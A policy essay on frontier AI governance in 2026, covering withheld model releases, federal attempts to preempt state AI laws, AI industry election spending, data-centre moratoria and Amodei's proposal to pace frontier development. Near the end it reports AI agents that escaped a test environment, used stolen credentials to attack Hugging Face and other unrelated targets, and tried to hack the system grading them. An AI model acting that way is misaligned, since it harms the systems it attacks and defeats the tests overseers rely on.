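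These checks help show that the model was powerful, but not whether nine weeks was the right delay or whether Anthropic chose the right partners. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic needed to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it could have explained its choice of partners in more detail without exposing any.

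In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accepts that companies should not make such decisions alone. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and he wants the government to be able to block a release that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. But his proposal would not give anyone outside the company a say in who gets a withheld model first, or a way to challenge a delay that lasts too long.

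Outsiders had a more practical way to check OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, with the largest coming 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. By then two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size, so other researchers could study the supposed danger for themselves. Few outsiders could afford to copy a frontier model in 2026.

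OpenAI withheld a model again in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed customers by only weeks. Shelving the model went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, which makes its stated reason more believable, but the company had both set the standard and judged the result. Customers could not check that judgement because they could test only the successor, though evaluators working inside OpenAI could have.

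## The attempt to override US state AI laws

Congress has passed no law on how companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI must test and release frontier models, so most American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. An Illinois law will soon require independent audits. Since 2025, President Trump's administration and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law.

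### From a ten-year ban to a federal bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money as leverage against states that regulated AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the removal after giving up on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years.

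The White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* by Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman. Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

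In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard by the end of the year. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does* calls preemption the plan's main mechanism and says the plan is not a governance framework in any operational sense. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft bill the same month, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Her office's summary says the bill combines preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk with federal duties for frontier developers. In 2025 she had objected to blocking state rules before Congress had its own.

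The task force has not won a court ruling, but the state under the most pressure changed its law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to look for discrimination before using AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the Act's main duties began, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, because Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already preempt laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

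Two House members, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, tried a different approach, offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Their draft, published in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the complaint that the draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, meaning states could no longer add stricter rules.

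In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Its terms appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of recent spending on AI would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest of these developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess their models continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, for up to 90 days at a time. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children.

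| Date | Proposal | State laws it targets | Federal rules offered | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Most AI laws | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | "Onerous" AI laws | None yet | Lawsuits, no ruling |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Most laws on AI development | Light, through existing agencies | Congress has not acted |
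| July 2026 | Trade commission statement | Laws that conflict with federal rules | None new | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier-safety laws | Audits, reports, emergency orders | Sponsor is rewriting it |

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan announced a new version of the bill that would set minimum standards states could exceed, rather than limit what states could require. It may be hard to tell which state laws would remain in force. A state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but exempt more companies, and someone would have to decide whether that law protects people more or less than the federal one. The current bill lapses in January, when the new Congress meets. Democrats plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

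### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Joshua Levine makes the opportunity-cost case against state AI regulation in a paper for the Cato Institute. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and fewer than 100 became law. Many of those laws ordered studies or banned sexual deepfakes, and Levine mostly accepts them. He worries more about the few laws that regulate AI models themselves, with Colorado's as his main example. He argues that these laws could delay uses of AI in every industry at once.

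Levine cites bank forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent, but does not estimate how much of this gain state laws would prevent. That depends on two missing numbers, the share of AI uses the laws would delay and the length of the delay. Suppose AI would add $300 billion a year to American output. If state laws delayed a tenth of its uses by six months, the loss would be 300 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $15 billion. If they delayed a hundredth by one month, it would be $250 million.

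Levine's evidence from Europe can't separate the effect of regulation on investment from other causes. In 2023, American start-ups received 165 per cent more venture capital than those in the EU, and he blames European regulation for much of the difference. But the United States was far ahead before the GDPR or the AI Act existed, and it also has a single large market, deeper pools of capital and one main language.

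The best-known dollar figure for the cost of conflicting state rules concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate assumed that every state would pass such a law, but only about 20 have passed broad privacy laws since. It also leaves out any benefits of the laws.

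The cost of complying with many state laws depends heavily on how much they overlap. Suppose a company spends $40,000 to comply with one state's AI law. If 20 states pass completely different laws, it spends $800,000. If each law after the first costs only $10,000 because the company already meets most of its requirements, it spends $230,000. New York's and California's laws on frontier AI are closer to the second case, because New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it nearer to California's law.

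Companies may also avoid tailoring products to each state by following the strictest large state's rules everywhere, which Levine calls the "Sacramento Effect". People in smaller states then live with rules made by politicians they can't vote out. That is a good democratic argument for a national law, but not for banning state laws without replacing them, because that would leave those people without rules from any legislature.

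### The small-company argument

Start-up investors say that regulation protects big companies, which can afford lawyers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, campaigns under the name "Little Tech". Levine makes the same argument about audits and impact assessments, and also warns of regulatory capture. The GDPR studies give this argument some support.

The argument is strongest against laws like Colorado's original Act. That law covered companies that used AI in important decisions as well as those that built it, so a small software firm selling a hiring tool could have faced new duties. Dozens of Colorado start-ups and small businesses complained to Polis and the legislature. But large incumbents also objected, and xAI sued.

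Frontier-safety laws leave out nearly all small companies. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. On a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training would take about 70 million hours and cost about $140 million. Newer chips lower the cost, but few start-ups could train such a model, and most of the bill's duties start only at $1 billion of spending. But the definition also counts later modifications, so a start-up that substantially changed someone else's frontier model might have to publish a transparency report.

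Overriding only the frontier laws would therefore mainly help the leading AI companies. A broad moratorium would also help small companies, but it would free the incumbents from the only laws written specifically for them. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America made a similar charge against the White House plan in *Quick React* (2026), writing that it protects "Big Tech bottom lines over everyday people".

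The incumbents disagree about how AI should be regulated nationally. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry regulate itself through a national body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the stockbrokers' body enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency. An AI body with neither would give companies a national standard without public oversight.

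### What the states provide

State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general told Congress in a May 2025 letter that it would destroy reasonable state efforts against known harms without replacing them with a federal scheme. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Many of these officials probably had little reason to defend California's policies, but they wanted to keep their own power to act.

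That power matters more because Congress has been slow. In late September 2026, the only AI measure it seemed able to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A ten-year ban would have stopped states from responding to dangers that nobody foresaw in 2025, unless Congress voted to lift it. A three-year ban would restrict states less because it would expire sooner.

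Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies, much as software engineers build up "technical debt" when they ship a product with shortcuts that make later changes harder. Congress never dealt with the main problems of data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, all of which AI companies now depend on. A law aimed at a few frontier developers would leave those markets as they are. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection.

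State oversight of AI is modest. The California and New York laws rely mostly on companies to describe and report on themselves. Independent checks are only beginning, with the Illinois audits and a California law under which the state will approve outside evaluators.

The federal government has acted more forcefully than any state, but without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent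 catastrophic risk only by using the act's own emergency orders. They would have to give written reasons for each order, and companies could appeal it in court.

### The race with China

The administration's main argument for preemption is that state rules would let China take the lead in AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes three assumptions behind cutting safety rules to win the race, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice."

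The first is that a lead will last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a country would be trading lasting safety for a short advantage. His conclusion holds only if a short lead is worth little. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner decisive power would consider even a two-month lead very valuable.

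The second assumption is that rules slow companies down, and Abiri's evidence against it is weaker. He cites a pilot in which 67 per cent of participants said the US standards agency's risk framework streamlined their work, but that framework is voluntary. He also cites a 15 per cent rise in funding for financial start-ups that joined a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox lets companies test products under supervision with some relief from the usual rules, which is what Levine recommends. Abiri also notes that European AI investment rose 80 per cent, but it might have risen more under lighter rules.

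The third is that a country gains security by going faster. Abiri argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, helps small groups build biological weapons later, and would eventually push both countries to deploy systems they can't control. Since each country cites the other's speed as a reason to drop its own safeguards, both become less safe. The argument is strong for dangers that cross borders, though a country that kept its rules while its rival dropped them would still face some of those dangers.

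None of this shows that the state laws slow anyone down. A company can publish a safety framework while it trains its next model. Trahan points out that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that California still has many of the world's top AI companies. That is weak evidence, because few companies would move their headquarters within eleven months. But the administration has offered no example of a state transparency law delaying a model.

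### Who paid for influence

AI companies have an interest in the China argument. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would decide the outcome of a global competition. Wei and colleagues would call this agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions politicians consider. Of the 17 policy specialists they interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy such as lobbying, and ten named influence over academic research. These are the opinions of a small group, and the study did not measure whether industry influence changed any law.

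Lobbying disclosures report total spending but rarely show what the money bought. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta spent about $24 million. Those sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

Election spending soon became much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The total includes money from both sides of the preemption fight.

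Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. So start-up investors were campaigning alongside the president of one of the largest incumbents. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its backers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic is also an incumbent, and rules requiring safety frameworks add little to its burden because it already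 publishes one.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Using federal records, Sledge counted a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on all primaries. The spending against Bores may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

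By late October, the networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into close general election races. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

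The results are hard to interpret that way, because Democrats won widely and many of the advertisements were about other themes. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that committees on both sides have also spent on state races, which help decide who writes the laws at issue.

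### Has any state law delayed a deployment?

State laws have kept some AI products from users. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and the maker of Ash, a therapy app, blocked people there from using it. They could still talk to general chatbots, and nobody has measured what they lost without Ash or what harm they avoided. The incumbents were therapists, and the state's association of social workers supported the ban. New York's law on self-driving cars also helps keep robotaxis off the state's roads. The FRONTIER Act would leave both kinds of law in place, because it preserves state regulation of how people use AI.

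No state law has been documented to delay a frontier model. Colorado replaced its Act before the main duties began, and the Illinois audits have not started, so California's SB 53 is the best test so far. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model five months after SB 53 took effect, and it had withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily. In 2026, the federal export controls were the clearest case of a government interrupting access to a frontier model.

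A small delay could still escape notice. Economists' comparison after Italy's ChatGPT block would not work here, because developers usually release a frontier model in every American state on the same day. If California's paperwork held up a launch by a week, people in Texas would wait too. To detect such a delay, researchers would need the companies' internal schedules that show when a model was ready and which task finished last.

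## Proposals to halt data-centre construction

A halt to data-centre construction would visibly slow AI companies, which California's frontier-safety law has not done. Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Some politicians want a moratorium, or temporary ban, on new ones, partly to check the power of the few companies and billionaires who own them. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, endorsed a national moratorium on 16 December 2025. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025).

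### The bill in Congress

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for about 17,000 American homes, if they have liquid cooling or unusually power-hungry racks of computers. Work would have to stop at once, even on half-built sites and on upgrades to existing ones. The ban would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws to ensure that:

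- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective;
- workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, and government policies prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres get no subsidies, create union jobs, and don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment;
- communities can reject a data centre that would affect them.

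Some of these conditions have little to do with construction. The first would create the kind of licence that Carpenter and Ezell found a poor fit for general-purpose AI. The second may be impossible to meet in full, since any useful labour-saving technology displaces some workers. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, but repeal would need the president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate.

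Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, also called for a national moratorium that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that the idea had little support elsewhere in Congress.

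Its prospects improved a little after the November elections. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November several senior House Democrats and two newly elected ones called on Congress to pass the Sanders bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill, which lapses in January. President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, could veto a new version.

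### Moratoria in New York and Maine

New York has the only statewide halt. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that paused certain state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes a study of data centres' effects on electricity, water, air, noise and poor communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists the exceptions: projects whose permit applications were already complete can go ahead, local permits are unaffected, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

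The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It would also impose permanent duties on data centres as small as one megawatt. On 2 December, supporters were still urging Hochul to sign it, as Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ expects her to veto it, according to its *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

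Some towns acted before the state did. On 7 May 2026 the board of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously approved a six-month ban at a meeting where more than 350 residents came to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt site, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Perth, another New York town, passed a one-year ban. By July more than 150 American localities were considering restrictions, according to CoStar News' *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development* (2026).

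Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project under way at a former paper mill.

These decisions involved more public oversight than the withdrawal of Hochul's robotaxi plan. Lysander's elected board voted in front of the people affected, and New York's legislators voted for a moratorium before the governor imposed her own. Her order must also include a public hearing and a comment period.

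### The argument for a halt

The argument for a halt starts with who sets the pace of AI. The bill's findings list five billionaires with a combined fortune of about $1.6 trillion, including Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, and quote two others on the list, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, predicting that AI will replace all or most human work. On WNYC's radio programme *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, Sanders described opponents of data centres asking why they should help corporations "owned by the wealthiest people in the world".

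The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives the fullest version of this anti-incumbent argument. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that pushing AI into every part of life gives the companies and their owners power well beyond their money. Employers, landlords and public agencies use AI on people who never chose it. On this view, talk of superhuman AI and of a race with China distracts the public from how concentrated the market is.

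*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of the AI Now Institute's report, explains why the largest companies might keep their lead even if AI became cheap. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that needed much less computing than rival models, and many people expected this to weaken the leading American companies. But cheaper AI attracts more users, who still need computers to run it on. Microsoft rents out computing through its cloud service, so it can profit whichever model its customers choose. The most advanced models also still need enormous amounts of computing, which few companies can afford.

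The Sanders bill only partly fits this analysis. It cites warnings that AI could wipe out humanity and predictions by chief executives that AI will soon do most office work. These resemble the stories that the AI Now Institute thinks help the industry, since a company that claims its product will replace all workers is also advertising it.

The next step in the argument is that the public pays for the expansion. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a campaign page, projects that American AI could use as much electricity as 28 million households and as much water as 18.5 million households. At average household use, the electricity would be roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year, or about 7 per cent of the country's total. Utilities may have to build power stations and lines to meet this demand, and they often spread the cost over all their customers.

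In return, towns get few permanent jobs. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana power company's finding that, for the same amount of power, data centres create a hundredth as many jobs as other industries. Electricians and other well-paid builders often travel from project to project, so even the construction work may not go to local people.

The last step in the argument is that a halt gives democratic institutions time to respond. "A moratorium will give us time", Sanders said when he introduced the bill, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. Companies would also have a strong reason to help pass a law instead of blocking one, because under a moratorium they could build again only after Congress acted, whereas now they keep building while legislators argue.

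That is an advantage, but the same deadlock that has kept Congress from regulating AI could keep the ban in place for years. New York's pause is more likely to produce something, because it gives a named agency a defined task. The study may settle how to protect water supplies and electricity customers, but it won't address who controls AI or what happens to people who lose their jobs to it. A halt to construction also doesn't stop companies from running harmful products in the data centres they already have.

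### What a halt would cost

Opponents of the moratorium say that New York will lose investment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion, but a delay costs investors less than that. If they would have earned 8 per cent a year, waiting one year costs them about $800 million. New Yorkers would mostly lose jobs and tax revenue.

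A developer wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre on the site of an old arms factory in the village of Ilion. The developer promises more than 1,000 construction jobs and at least 274 permanent ones, including those from housing and shops on the site. If the project were delayed by a year, Ilion would lose a year of the permanent jobs and get the construction jobs later, and if the developer left, it would lose them all.

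The tax loss can also be large. Another developer plans a $2 billion data centre in Tonawanda, near Buffalo. If local governments taxed its full cost at 2 per cent a year, each year of delay would cost them $40 million, though tax breaks could eliminate much of that. The grid operator's backlog had put the Tonawanda application on hold before Hochul's order, so the moratorium may add less than a year to the wait.

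A state moratorium can do residents considerable harm while barely slowing AI, because construction can move elsewhere. A critic quoted in 6sqft's *New York imposes nation's first one-year ban on new large data centers* warns that tens of thousands of jobs could go to other states. New York already had the eighth-highest household electricity prices in the country, which had limited data-centre growth there compared with states like Texas and Ohio. If a project moves to Ohio, New York loses the jobs but the country keeps them, and AI companies get their computing almost as soon as planned.

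A national ban would slow AI deployment much more, and companies would try to build abroad. To stop them, the Sanders bill would forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the export ban would affect Britain and Japan as well as China, though China could keep building with its own chips. The export ban would make the moratorium harder to evade, but it would also extend the delay to people who have no vote in American elections.

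The larger loss would be whatever people would have done with the computers that a halt kept from being installed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The size of the effect depends on how much customers would cut their use as prices rose. If demand for AI computing would grow by half in a year at today's prices, but a ban kept the supply fixed, prices would have to rise until customers used a third less than they would have at today's prices.

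| Fall in use when the price rises 1% | Price rise needed to balance demand and supply | New bill for a hospital that spends $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 125% | $450,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $300,000 |
| 2% | 22% | $245,000 |

These invented figures assume the hospital keeps using the same amount of computing. A hospital or laboratory that could not pay would have to use less, while a bank or an advertising company could outbid it. New York's exemption for medical and research sites would not help a hospital that rents computing from a commercial cloud company, whose data centres serve all kinds of customers. The Sanders bill does not exempt even a university's own AI data centre.

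### Whether existing owners would gain

Higher prices would go to whoever already owned data centres, and the largest owners are the companies that the moratorium is meant to restrain. An owner gives up the profit from expanding but earns more on what it has. If its costs stay the same, it comes out ahead when

price rise > g × m

where g is the growth in capacity it had planned, and m is its profit as a share of revenue. An owner that planned to grow by 50 per cent and makes a 20 per cent profit would gain from the ban if prices rose by more than 10 per cent. In the example, they rise by at least 22 per cent. A start-up that rents all its computing would pay the higher price and gain nothing.

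AI Now's analysis also suggests that a halt to construction would help the largest companies. If they stay powerful by controlling the cloud, stopping others from building their own protects that control. The largest drug companies gained sales in a similar way when regulation weakened their competitors.

The Sanders bill limits the advantage that a construction halt would give owners of existing data centres, because it also bans upgrades. If replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade, these data centres would gradually become outdated, and their owners could not use the ban to pull further ahead. Companies with half-built sites would lose heavily because work on them would stop. Long contracts would keep some owners from raising prices. An AI developer that uses its own data centres would gain only if slower growth hurt its rivals more than it hurt the developer.

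There is no direct evidence that a moratorium has enriched existing owners. New York's moratorium covers too small a share of the country's computing to affect national prices, and customers can use data centres in other states. It may still help developers whose applications were complete by 14 July, because they can build while their local rivals wait. The industry opposes a national ban, which suggests that it does not expect to profit from one overall. But the opponents include companies that want to build, and even a company that expected higher prices for a year or two might oppose a ban because it feared what Congress would demand before lifting it.

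Congress could tax any extra profits that data-centre owners make during the moratorium, or require them to reserve some capacity for hospitals, universities and small firms at regulated prices. The bill does neither. It makes sharing AI's wealth a condition for ending the moratorium, so owners could keep any extra profits until then.

### Charging data centres for the grid

Other proposals allow construction but try to make data centres cover their own costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that policies too often target the scale of AI rather than its effects on the wider system. Some of the industry's critics also prefer this approach. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a legitimate problem but that a national moratorium was a "blunt and economically costly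 response".

One remedy is a special electricity tariff that makes data centres pay for the equipment they need. Suppose the lines and substations for a new data centre cost a utility $50 million a year, and the data centre uses a fifth of the utility's electricity. If every customer pays the same price per unit, the other customers pay $40 million of the cost, or an average of $40 a year each if there are a million of them. Under the tariff, the data centre pays the full $50 million.

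The utility also needs protection in case the data centre closes early, because its other customers could be left paying for equipment nobody uses. Under Hochul's order, New York's regulators must consider several safeguards, including payments before construction and an insurance pool. She had earlier required data centres to generate their own power or pay a premium for grid electricity, under rules due to take effect within a year.

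Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring data centres to have their own power source. This would address a cost the tariff does not cover, since a large new customer can push up the market price of electricity even if it pays for all the power lines it needs. But if the new source is a gas plant, people living nearby would be exposed to its pollution. The House has overwhelmingly passed a weaker bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for their electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A Senate bill by Ohio Republican Jon Husted would make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment they need, but it has stalled even though Trump said he would sign it.

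Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a policy between a tariff and a ban. The statewide moratorium he favours would exempt any project that doesn't raise water or power bills, pollute, or depend on secret deals. Developers who met these conditions could build without waiting for Congress to pass broad economic reforms.

These remedies deal with electricity bills much more cheaply than a national halt would. They do little about concentrated wealth, and requiring large payments before construction could even favour the richest companies, which can raise the money most easily. Publicly owned computing, or rules that make it easy for customers to switch cloud providers, would do more to address the power of Microsoft or Amazon.

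## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and the antitrust dispute

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the AI industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

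### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei gives two reasons. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He fears this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason is an incident in July, when Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reported an attack by an unknown intruder. Within a week OpenAI admitted that its AI agents were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little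 economic damage. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, which Amodei still thinks made little sense at the time. He doubts the extra months would have been useful, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

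The argument matches the rule for quasi-option value, that waiting is worthwhile only if people can learn something in the meantime. For research, it is a good reason to prefer a slowdown now to one in 2023. But Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how to use AI, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too.

### Embedded evaluators and two kinds of coordination

The first of Amodei's three steps is to embed evaluators in every frontier company. They would come from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and would have the same sort of access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other developers. Without such checks, no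 company could be sure that its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace.

Next, the companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever verifiable agreements they could with authoritarian governments, above all China. He doesn't insist that the steps happen strictly in this order.

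### What he thinks slowing would cost

Amodei takes the opportunity cost seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But he doesn't estimate how many deaths a year or two of pacing would cause.

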